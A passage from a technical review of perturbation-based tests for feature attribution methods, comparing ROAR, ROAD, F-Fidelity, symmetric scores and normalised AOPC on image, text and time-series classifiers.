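Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2023) that a network trained on altered data need not use the same features as the original. Hooker and colleagues accept that the two models differ. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and that if it doesn't, the pixels were either useless or redundant. If the test is repeated with different shares of the pixels removed, accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of any redundant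 information is gone. This helps a tester find redundant information in the data, but it doesn't show which copy the original classifier was using.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. Only four of its 16 features contain class information. When the tester removed the other twelve first, a linear model without retraining quickly lost accuracy, while a retrained one lost none until the tester reached the informative four. Hooker and colleagues treat the early loss as an error of the test. However, all 16 features share one strong random disturbance, and a least-squares model can use the twelve uninformative features to subtract it from the other four. Such a model relies on the twelve, so its accuracy falls when they are removed, and a test of that model should show this. The retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four informative features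 alone, so removing the rest does not reduce its accuracy.

ROAR thus measures where the class information lies in the data more directly than how a given model uses it. Song and colleagues give an extreme example in which the label equals the first of two random binary features. If an attribution gives the top rank to whichever feature a model uses, ROAR will sometimes remove the second feature, and the label can still be predicted from the first. A ranking that always puts the first feature on top gets the best possible score without depending on the model, because ROAR then removes the information about the label.

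Researchers still use ROAR to support claims about models. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after its method removed half the pixels, lower than for any competing method, and concludes that the method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The result supports a claim about which pixels are informative, but the claim about the model also needs a test on the original network. Song and colleagues would also want a measure of how smooth the maps are.

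### Class information in the mask

Retraining creates a further problem because the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this in passing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues worked out how it distorts the score in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022).

One example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the tester paints over it in grey. A network retrained on the altered images can still tell where the object was by checking which side is grey.

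The general argument uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and $x'$ the altered image. The accuracy a retrained network can reach depends closely on $I(x';C)$.

The altered image and the mask together carry a certain amount of information about the class. One can count it by taking the mask first and adding whatever the image contributes beyond it, $I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M)$. Or one can take the image first and add whatever the mask contributes, $I(C;x') + I(C;M|x')$. The totals must be equal, so

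$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')$$

The tester wants to measure $I(C;x'|M)$, the class information in the remaining pixel values. The test result also includes $I(C;M)$, the class information in the mask. The subtracted term cancels $I(C;M)$ only to the extent that the mask is hard to infer from the altered image.

In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining background contains 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1. Grey paint makes the mask fully visible, so the subtracted term is 0 and the result is 0 + 1 - 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. A fill that blended in perfectly would hide the mask, so the subtracted term would be 1 and the result would be 0 + 1 - 1 = 0 bits. The retrained network could then do no better than chance.

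Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal about an image's class by training a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from one SmoothGrad variant, the network reached nearly 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The leak mainly affects retrained networks, because the original network was not trained to associate masks with classes. It can still affect the original network, since any classifier may label a grey, bird-shaped cut-out as a bird.

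### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

To hide which pixels were removed, Rong and colleagues use a method they call noisy linear imputation, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method sets up an equation for each missing pixel and solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to spot the exact averages. A network trained to detect filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour and far more with this method.

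They then ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test and computed the rank correlation between the results.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, MoRF | .15 | .84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | .09 | .94 |
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | -.01 | .61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | .01 | .58 |

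With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It also tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

The versions could agree because they share a bias, so these correlations don't show that they are right. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, more often than it improved the ROAR score. The agreement may also be specific to this experiment, which tested eight variants of only two methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. A later review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently. Like inpainting, though to a lesser degree, the fill can also put back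 some of the evidence the tester removed, because it comes from the surroundings.

### Training the model on partly blanked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the usual statement of the problem. They argue that a drop in a particular trained model's confidence is unambiguous, because the tester replaced some features and that changed the output. Asking what the model would have done if it had seen such inputs in training means asking about a different model.

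Another objection is that a score can depend on accidents such as the model's random starting weights, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. For example, a language model might learn to classify the sentiment of single words without ever seeing the special token that stands for a missing word. Its output for that token comes from such accidents, so a score that compares real words with the token depends on them too.

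One solution is to include blanked inputs in the original training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words kept, under the same label. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points over six data sets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with random words removed. The way of removing words, which had made a difference of 10 points or more for ordinary models, hardly mattered for models trained this way.

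The evaluation scores changed a lot. The table shows how many percentage points of confidence the model lost on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, when it received only the selected words. Lower scores are better. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the text. Anchors looks for words that almost always determine the prediction. Parallel Local Search, Hase and colleagues' method, searches directly for the words with the best score.

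| Method | Ordinary model | Trained on blanked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | -1.65 | 14.16 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

LIME and Anchors swap ranks between the two columns, and their confidence intervals don't overlap in either one. A practitioner would therefore choose a different one depending on how the model was trained.

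On other data sets, the scores for removing the selected words shrank. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the loss of confidence under a random search for the most damaging words fell from 55.78 to 31.62 points. Hase and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. Training with missing words may also teach a model to use several pieces of evidence instead of one, in which case the smaller loss is real. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

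Turbé and colleagues used the same idea for time series. In each training batch they replaced between 0 and 80% of the time steps with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps, and they used the same noise later in the test. They trained three types of network on three data sets. In one of these, the networks had to detect right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder, from heart recordings. The table gives the area under the curve of the relative drop in class probability as noise replaces the top-ranked steps, so higher is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by trying random orders of the features, and DeepLiftShap compares the network's internal activations with those for several reference inputs.

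| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | .348 | .341 | .619 |
| Integrated Gradients | .326 | .313 | .581 |
| DeepLiftShap | .156 | .465 | .539 |
| KernelSHAP | .099 | .025 | .150 |
| Random order | .088 | .047 | .156 |

Shapley sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and data. KernelSHAP was close to random in all nine and below random in four. However, the ranking varies with the architecture, as DeepLiftShap's results show.

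A shift in distribution could still explain some of the drop, although Turbé and colleagues conclude that it no longer can. Training with random blocks of noise made the network familiar with the amount and type of damage, but an attribution might select the same part of every heartbeat, a pattern that random blocks would almost never produce. The table also includes only networks trained with noise, so it doesn't show how much that training changed the scores.

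### A fine-tuned copy for the evaluation

All this is of little use to someone whose model is already trained. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tune a copy of the model, training it a little further on inputs with random parts removed. They use the same copy to test every attribution method. Because the random masks don't depend on any attribution, the copy cannot learn a link between a method's masks and the classes.

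The test also stays within the maximum share of the input removed during fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed at most 10% of the input and the tester wants to examine the top-ranked half, the test removes a random fifth of that half, or 10% of the input.

Checking whether the resulting score is right requires attributions whose order of quality is known. Mixing increasing amounts of random noise into one attribution gave six versions, ordered from best to worst. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order when removing top-ranked features. Signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and -1 its exact reverse. "Partial removal" applies the random selection to the original model without fine-tuning.

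| Images and attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | .68 | .66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | -.81 | -.99 | -.20 | .60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | .69 | .83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | .97 | -.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the noisiest maps scored best. Noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, so scattered masks scored better here, whereas Song and colleagues found that compact masks scored better under ROAR. The effect of mask shape evidently depends on the data and the attribution, which makes it hard to correct for.

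In three of the four rows, partial removal without any fine-tuning did as well as F-Fidelity, so much of the improvement seems to come from removing less. Fine-tuning made a clear difference for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for one of two time-series data sets, a collection of boiler faults. On the boiler data, when the test kept the top-ranked features and removed features from the rest, the correlation was .22 for plain removal, .36 for ROAR, .53 for partial removal and .86 for F-Fidelity.

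The experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise added to an attribution. Zheng and colleagues' six versions don't test the harder task of choosing between two different methods, each with its own systematic errors. The copy is also a different model from the original, though it is more similar to it than a network trained from scratch. Hase and colleagues had already made this objection to an earlier proposal for a separate evaluation model.

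Some methods avoid retraining the whole network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* includes variants that fine-tune only the final classification layer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs.

### The question behind each test

Each remedy changes either the input or the model, and with it the question that the score answers.

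| Test | Model under test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | the original | Does the output fall when this fill replaces the features, for whatever reason? |
| ROAR | a new one for each attribution and share removed | Can a network still learn the classes from the remaining pixels and the mask? |
| ROAD | the original | Does accuracy fall when values estimated from the surroundings replace the features? |
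| Training on blanked inputs | a model that has practised with gaps | Does this model need the features, given what it learned to do without them? |
| F-Fidelity | a fine-tuned copy | Does the copy's accuracy fall when a random part of the top-ranked features is missing? |

A hospital that wants to check the explanations of a classifier already in use can use plain removal or ROAD, which test that classifier directly. It can test a fine-tuned copy instead only if the copy still relies on the same features. A hospital that has yet to choose a classifier can train one on blanked inputs from the start, then use, explain and test that same model, with a small loss of accuracy. ROAR suits a researcher who wants to know which parts of a heart recording contain information about a disease, whether or not any existing model uses them.

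## Removal order, step size, extent and summary score

After choosing the model and the replacement value, a tester still has to decide which end of the ranking to start from, how many features to remove at once, when to stop, and how to combine the outputs into one score. Any of these choices can change which attribution method scores best.

### Where removal stops

Suppose a model gives a heart recording a .90 probability of being "abnormal", and a tester removes the features that each of two attribution methods ranks highest.

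| Share removed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .50 | .70 |
| 20% | .45 | .50 |
| 30% | .42 | .20 |
| 40% | .40 | .10 |
| 50% | .38 | .05 |

If removal stops at 20%, the deletion scores are .475 for A and .60 for B, so A is better. If it stops at 50%, they are .43 and .31, so B is better. Both results are correct. Method A removes the most influential stretch of the recording first, and its later removals have little effect. Method B may have found two redundant irregular beats, so the output drops sharply only when both are gone.

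Removing everything doesn't solve the problem, because the later inputs least resemble the model's training data. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, also suggest that models use only a few words of a long text, so most removals don't change the output. In a 500-word review with ten decisive words, one method might remove all ten in the first ten steps and another in the first 20. The outputs would differ in at most about 20 of the 500 steps, so averaging over all the steps would make the difference between the methods look small.

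### Single features and patches

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) divided ImageNet photographs into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches. They combined these four patch counts with five fills and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50, making 40 set-ups. The fills were the data set's mean colour, content from other training images, colours from the image itself, simple inpainting from surrounding pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model.

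The researchers then measured how well each setting predicted whether a set-up would produce the most common ranking of attribution methods. Under MoRF, the number of patches and the fill each had a correlation of .57. Under LeRF, the correlations were .53 for the number of patches and .41 for the fill. The choice of network mattered less, with correlations of .23 under MoRF and .22 under LeRF. The fills have no natural order, and the researchers used whichever order gave the highest correlation, so the figures for the fill are probably too high.

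The best patch size also depends on the fill. When the researchers removed patches at random, the network stayed more confident in the original class with large patches if the fill was simple, but with small patches if it was inpainted. A few large grey patches leave the rest of a photograph intact, while thousands of small ones cover it with an artificial pattern. But an inpainting model can fill a small gap more convincingly than a large one.

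### Signed and absolute scores

A tester who removes patches has to combine the pixel scores in each patch, usually by averaging them. The result depends on whether the scores keep their signs.

In a linear model, it is better to keep the signs of the attributions when ranking features for removal. Suppose three features contribute 3, -2 and 1 to an output of 2, and the tester replaces them with zero one at a time. Removing them in signed order (3, 1, -2) gives outputs of -1, -2 and 0, so the deletion score, which is the mean of these outputs, is -1. Removing them in order of size alone (3, -2, 1) gives outputs of -1, 1 and 0, for a worse score of 0.

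Deep networks can behave differently. With 25 patches, Blücher and colleagues measured an area between the LeRF and MoRF curves of .05 for gradient times input with signs and .19 without. Removing the signs barely changed the area for Integrated Gradients, from .23 to .24. Gradient times input probably changed so much because neighbouring pixels' scores often differ in sign, so averaging them cancels much of the signal. The saliency map, which has no signs, scored .25, so it looked five times as good as gradient times input with signs but only about a third better than the version without.

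### Probabilities and logits

The tester can record the class probability or the class logit. For two classes, let $z$ be the first class's logit minus the second's. The probability of the first class is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which hardly changes with $z$ while the model is very confident. In the following example, $z$ starts at 6, a probability of .998.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | Average |
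|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, logit difference | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Method B, logit difference | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Method A, probability | .953 | .953 | .953 |
| Method B, probability | .998 | .731 | .864 |

Lower is better, so A scores better on logits and B on probabilities. With more than two classes, the probability can also fall because another class's logit rises, even if the explained class's logit stays the same. Blücher and colleagues recorded probabilities, while *Back to the Baseline* and *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) used logits.

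### One network and five rankings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, gave an early warning about these settings. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where it reached 86% accuracy, and ran their tests on all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods:

- sensitivity, another name for the saliency map;
- gradient times input;
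- DeepSHAP, a SHAP variant for neural networks;
- deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output score back through the layers and gives no negative scores.

They added the Sobel edge filter for comparison. They removed up to 100 single pixels, just under 10% of the image, in MoRF and LeRF order, and replaced them with either the mean colour of the data set or a random colour.

They also computed a score based on correlation instead of area, by altering 100 randomly chosen pixels one at a time and correlating each drop in output with the pixel's attribution. This score uses the sizes of the attributions, but it misses effects that appear only when several pixels are altered together. An area would be useless here because, as Gomez and Mouchère (2023) point out in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, the average output is the same in any order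 if each alteration starts from the intact image.

Under MoRF, gradient times input ranked first with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first with random colours. Under LeRF, the ranking was the same for both colour settings but roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. Gradient times input came last, and the edge filter scored best, although it contains no information about the network. The average correlation score was close to zero for every method.

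Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition assign low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little information, which helps these methods under LeRF. Second, replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean only changes the contrast and leaves the edge visible, which hurts them under MoRF.

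The other reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores, so LeRF starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. Both methods did worse than a random order overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. A probability that high has almost no room to rise, so removing a pixel that really does count against the class brings no visible gain, while any damage to the image still lowers the score.

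### Three reliability checks

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether the scores were consistent, using three checks from psychological testing. They could not test whether the scores were valid, because they had no correct attributions to compare with. They likened each image to an examiner who grades the same set of attribution methods.

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which the images agree on the ranking of methods. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

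$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance. For example, suppose there are only two methods and one of them wins on 80% of a large set of images. Two randomly chosen images then disagree with probability 2 × .8 × .2 = .32. Chance disagreement is .5, so alpha is 1 - .32/.5 = .36.

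| Score | Mean colour | Random colour | Mean colour, no edge filter | Random colour, no edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .18 | .10 | .04 | .09 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | .29 | .15 | .19 | .07 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | .48 | .22 | .37 | .13 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | .05 | .13 | .06 | .15 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | .24 | .28 | .23 | .28 |

Alpha rose with the number of pixels removed, but it peaked at .48, below the .65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the average scores are a poor guide to which method will do best on a new image. That follows from the low values, but the averages themselves may still be precise. In the two-method example, one method would have to win on about 90% of images for alpha to reach .65, whereas an average over 10,000 images can identify the better method with far less agreement between images.

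Inter-method reliability is how closely the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image. Without the edge filter, the mean rank correlation between methods was .47 to .67 for MoRF and .13 to .18 for the correlation score.

Internal consistency is how much different scores agree about the same attribution method. The table gives rank correlations over all images, with the areas computed by removing 100 pixels.

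| Scores compared | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and MoRF | .34 | .11 | .00 | .24 | .17 |
| MoRF and LeRF | .28 | .53 | .77 | .16 | .11 |
| MoRF with mean and with random colour | .62 | .71 | .77 | .58 | .57 |

Tomsett and colleagues conclude from the generally low and variable values that the scores don't all measure the same thing. The correlations between MoRF and LeRF show less agreement than they seem to, because AOPC counts a drop in output as positive in both orders, although a large drop is a bad sign under LeRF. The positive correlation of .77 for DeepSHAP therefore means that the images on which it looks good under MoRF tend to be those on which it looks bad under LeRF.

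This could happen if the class output falls easily for some images, whichever pixels the tester removes. The high inter-method figures for MoRF fit this explanation, because such images would give every method a good MoRF score. The results for individual classes fit it too. Attributions for frogs had better MoRF scores and worse LeRF scores than those for other classes, so the output fell further in both removal orders.

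Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Gomez and Mouchère later measured alpha for 12 attribution methods and eight scores on five image collections. On photographs of cars, alpha was .61 for a score that masks the least relevant regions all at once and .07 for one that masks the most relevant regions. They then trained the network on masked images too, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Alpha for the most-relevant score rose from .07 to .36, but alpha for the least-relevant score fell from .61 to .50. Averaged over all scores and collections, alpha rose by .07.

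So low agreement between images is partly a result of how the network was trained. Higher agreement doesn't prove that a score is correct, since it could consistently rank the wrong method higher. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, have since adopted two of the checks for another kind of score, which measures how much of the attribution falls on the right photographs in a mosaic of four.

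### The area between the two curves

If some images lose their class easily in both orders, subtracting the MoRF curve from the LeRF curve should cancel much of the effect. Both DS and Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain do this. The symmetric relevance gain is the same area between the two curves, calculated over the removal of the whole image.

Their argument starts from a random order. Let $r$ be the average class probability as the tester removes patches at random, and let $M$ and $L$ be the averages under MoRF and LeRF. The gains over a random order are then

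$$\text{MoRF gain} = r - M, \qquad \text{LeRF gain} = L - r$$

The MoRF gain can't exceed $r$, and the LeRF gain can't exceed $1 - r$. If a gentle fill gives $r = .8$, MoRF has a range of .8 to separate good methods from random ones, and LeRF has only .2. If a harsh fill gives $r = .2$, the ranges are reversed. Adding the two gains cancels $r$ and leaves $L - M$, which can't exceed 1 with any fill.

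The experiments fit this account. The gap between methods grew with $r$ under MoRF (correlation .88) and shrank under LeRF (-.92). Across the 40 set-ups, MoRF produced 17 different rankings of six attribution methods and a random order, LeRF produced 23, and the symmetric score produced only 7. Those 7 differed in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to deep Taylor decomposition, the symmetric score had a variance of .0005 across set-ups, compared with .0110 for the MoRF gain and .0128 for the LeRF gain. Blücher and colleagues conclude that their score removes the dependence on the fill.

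Picard and colleagues tested this claim in an appendix to *Back to the Baseline*. They computed the symmetric score for 12 attribution methods and ten replacement values on a ResNet-50. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value as much as it had for deletion and insertion. They think this contradicts the earlier experiment because the fills used there did not remove enough information.

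That is probably only part of the explanation, because Blücher and colleagues did include a harsh fill, content from other training images, which quickly reduced the network's confidence in the original class. The number of methods matters too, since 12 methods form 66 pairs that could change places, and six form only 15. Picard and colleagues also recorded logits, which have no fixed upper limit, so the argument about the range from 0 to 1 doesn't apply to their test.

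The earlier linear example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ with $x = (0.5, 2)$, shows that the symmetric score can depend on the replacement value. With a replacement value of 0, the score is .5 for gradient times input and -.5 for the gradient. With -2, the two scores are swapped. Subtraction cancels a change that affects both curves equally, but here the replacement value changes which order is correct.

The symmetric score therefore seems to improve on either order alone, but the choice of fill still matters. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) used the symmetric score in an evaluation that took close to a billion model runs, all with the mean colour as the fill. Those runs can't show whether another fill would have produced the same ranking.

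### Low-ranked features in time series

In *Perturbation Effect*, Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) similarly found that, for time series, a drop in performance after removing the top-ranked features is misleading unless the score also takes the low-ranked ones into account. For example, suppose a classifier's output falls from .90 to .30 when a tester alters the top-ranked 10% of a recording. This drop is not strong support for the attribution if altering the bottom-ranked 10% also lowers the output from .90 to .30.

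They proposed a score, the Perturbation Effect Size, to complement the existing ones. In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), the same researchers extended this work with the Consistency-Magnitude-Index. As its name indicates, the index concerns both the consistency and size of an effect.

An average such as the mean DS does not show whether an attribution method has a small advantage on every recording or a large one on only a few. A method with a DS of .10 on each of ten recordings has a mean of .10, and so does a method with a DS of 1.00 on one recording and 0 on the other nine. The second method is no better than its own reverse on those nine recordings.

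### Comparing scores between models

Even perfect attributions can get different scores on different models. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models. Each takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. Removing a feature sets it to 0. "Or" means that one feature of the pair is enough, while "and" means that both are needed. The table gives the lowest and highest possible AOPC across all removal orders, averaged over the four steps.

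| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $.2x_1 + .3x_2 + .1x_3 + .4x_4$ | .50 | .75 |
| $.1x_2 + .7x_3 + .2x_4$ | .35 | .90 |
| $.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + .3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | .325 | .60 |
| $.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + .3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | .65 | .925 |

In the top model, the correct MoRF order produces drops of .4, .7, .9 and 1, which average .75. In the second, the drops are .7, .9, 1 and 1, averaging .90. The second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature. An AOPC of .65 is the worst possible result for the last model and unattainable for the third.

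Taking the difference between LeRF and MoRF doesn't help, because even with perfect attributions, DS is .25 for the top model and .55 for the second. The symmetric score therefore has the same limit of 1 for every model only in theory.

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to express each score as a position between the two limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

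Perfect attributions for the two linear models then both score 1. Finding the limits is difficult because an exact search has to consider 479 million orders for a text of 12 words. For longer texts, a beam search replaces the exact search. It starts with single words, keeps the few with the most extreme effect, extends each with every remaining word in turn, again keeps the most extreme few, and continues until all words have been removed. It runs once for each limit. With a beam of five, this took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, but models trained on one collection of news articles needed a beam of 1,000.

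In tests on language models, the highest possible AOPC for short restaurant and business reviews was around .3 for one model and .8 for another, so a score of .25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations, with rank correlations between raw and normalised results as low as .25. It rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model, where the correlations were .81 or higher.

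Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare raw scores between models, including Hase and colleagues' work on blanked inputs. Hase and colleagues' finding that LIME and Anchors swapped ranks still holds, because each ranking came from a single model. But the smaller loss of confidence they found on BoolQ is harder to interpret, since the two models' scores may have had different limits.

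Normalisation can itself make a correct attribution score too low. The upper limit comes from a search for the most damaging removal order, and the search can select an order because the model responds erratically to unfamiliar inputs, which sets the limit too high.

### Removing equal amounts of text

The tests so far remove the same number of features for every attribution method. Some tests for language models do not. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine two scores that use each word's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping or removing that word. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the next word before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when the whole input is blank. Then

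$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS is high if the kept words are enough to preserve the prediction, and Soft-NC is high if removing the same words changes it. A method that gives high scores to many words therefore keeps more text in the Soft-NS test and removes more in the Soft-NC test. The table shows the effect for a Llama model on film reviews. Value Zeroing blanks a word's internal representation, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

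| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | .032 | .004 |
| Attention | 17 | .052 | .004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | .089 | .005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | .087 | .006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | .138 | .013 |
| Random scores | 80 | .132 | .005 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table on Soft-NS, apparently because they kept at least four times as many words.

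Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. For example, scores of .81 and .01 average .41, while their square roots, .9 and .1, average .50. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from .05 to .95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The correction preserves the ranking of the words but changes the relative sizes of their scores. In the example, the first score falls from 81 times the second to nine times, so the test no longer evaluates exactly the attribution the method produced.

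With equal amounts of text, random scores came last on average for Soft-NS on both language models tested. On Soft-NC, they still beat three of the eight methods on one model, and on the other they beat two and tied with a third. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about half of the words. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

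Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on a single data set, BoolQ. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and the methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ but all scored below 1 on the other four data sets, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model falls from .92 to .55, behind attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT.

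## Differences between classes measured on real time series

An average over all inputs can hide that nearly all of a perturbation score comes from one class. An older benchmark, *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023), already contained a hint of this. It tested seven attribution methods with 16 replacement strategies on three public data sets. FordA and FordB contain sensor recordings of 500 time steps, in which a network has to detect an anomaly. ElectricDevices contains recordings of 96 time steps from seven classes.

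Nine of the strategies overwrite single time steps, and seven overwrite stretches one-tenth as long as the recording. The researchers overwrote the steps with attributions above a threshold, lowered that threshold from the 99th percentile to the 25th, and counted the recordings whose predicted label changed in the process.

| Data set | Recordings | Usual number of changed labels | Highest number |
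|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 1,743 to 1,746 (48%) | 2,088 (58%) |
| FordB | 3,636 | 1,777 or 1,778 (49%) | 3,472 (95%) |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | varied widely | 8,906 (99.8%) |

The usual numbers come from overwriting single steps. Every method except occlusion produced them, under all nine strategies on FordA and eight of the nine on FordB. The altered recordings probably almost all ended up in the same class, so only those that started in the other class changed their label. This would fit the class sizes, since the smaller class makes up 48.7% of the FordA recordings and 48.8% of the FordB ones. It would be odd for six different methods to be equally good under so many replacements.

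The totals alone don't prove this, but Schlegel and Keim suspected a shortcut of this kind in their FordB network. It seemed to recognise one class by a certain range of values and to put everything else in the other class. If so, the usual count reflects class size more than attribution quality.

Overwriting whole stretches sometimes changed labels in both classes. With zeros on FordB, KernelSHAP changed 3,472 labels and occlusion only 1,557, although the changes came after the test had overwritten much of the recording. High counts on ElectricDevices are less impressive, because a network that assigned every altered recording to the same class would change between 73% and 94% of the labels, depending on the class.

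### One class responds

Baer and colleagues measured the scores separately for each class. They used the same three data sets and a fourth, Wafer, which contains sensor recordings from semiconductor production. Its two classes make up 11% and 89% of the test set. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each data set and explained the predicted class with gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and occlusion.

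They sampled 300 test recordings per class. For each one, they removed time steps in LeRF and MoRF order, 2% at a time up to 50%, and computed the DS. They had six named replacements:

- zero, which is also the mean, because the data are standardised;
- a local mean of the time step and those just before it, over a tenth of the recording;
- normal noise with the recording's own mean and spread;
- uniform noise between the recording's minimum and maximum;
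- the original value with its sign flipped;
- the recording's maximum minus the original value.

They also tried nine constants from -2 to 2.

Occlusion usually had the highest average score, often closely followed by Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. Plain gradients never scored above zero on the two Ford data sets. Occlusion's average was highest with either zero or the local mean as the replacement value in seven of the eight combinations of data set and network. Someone who saw only these averages would probably choose occlusion and test it with one of those two replacements.

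The results look quite different for each class. On FordB, with InceptionTime and the local mean, many class 1 recordings had high scores under occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, and hardly any had negative scores. For class 0, the scores of all three methods clustered tightly around zero. Gradients and SmoothGrad had mostly negative scores for class 1, and their class 0 scores were also centred near zero.

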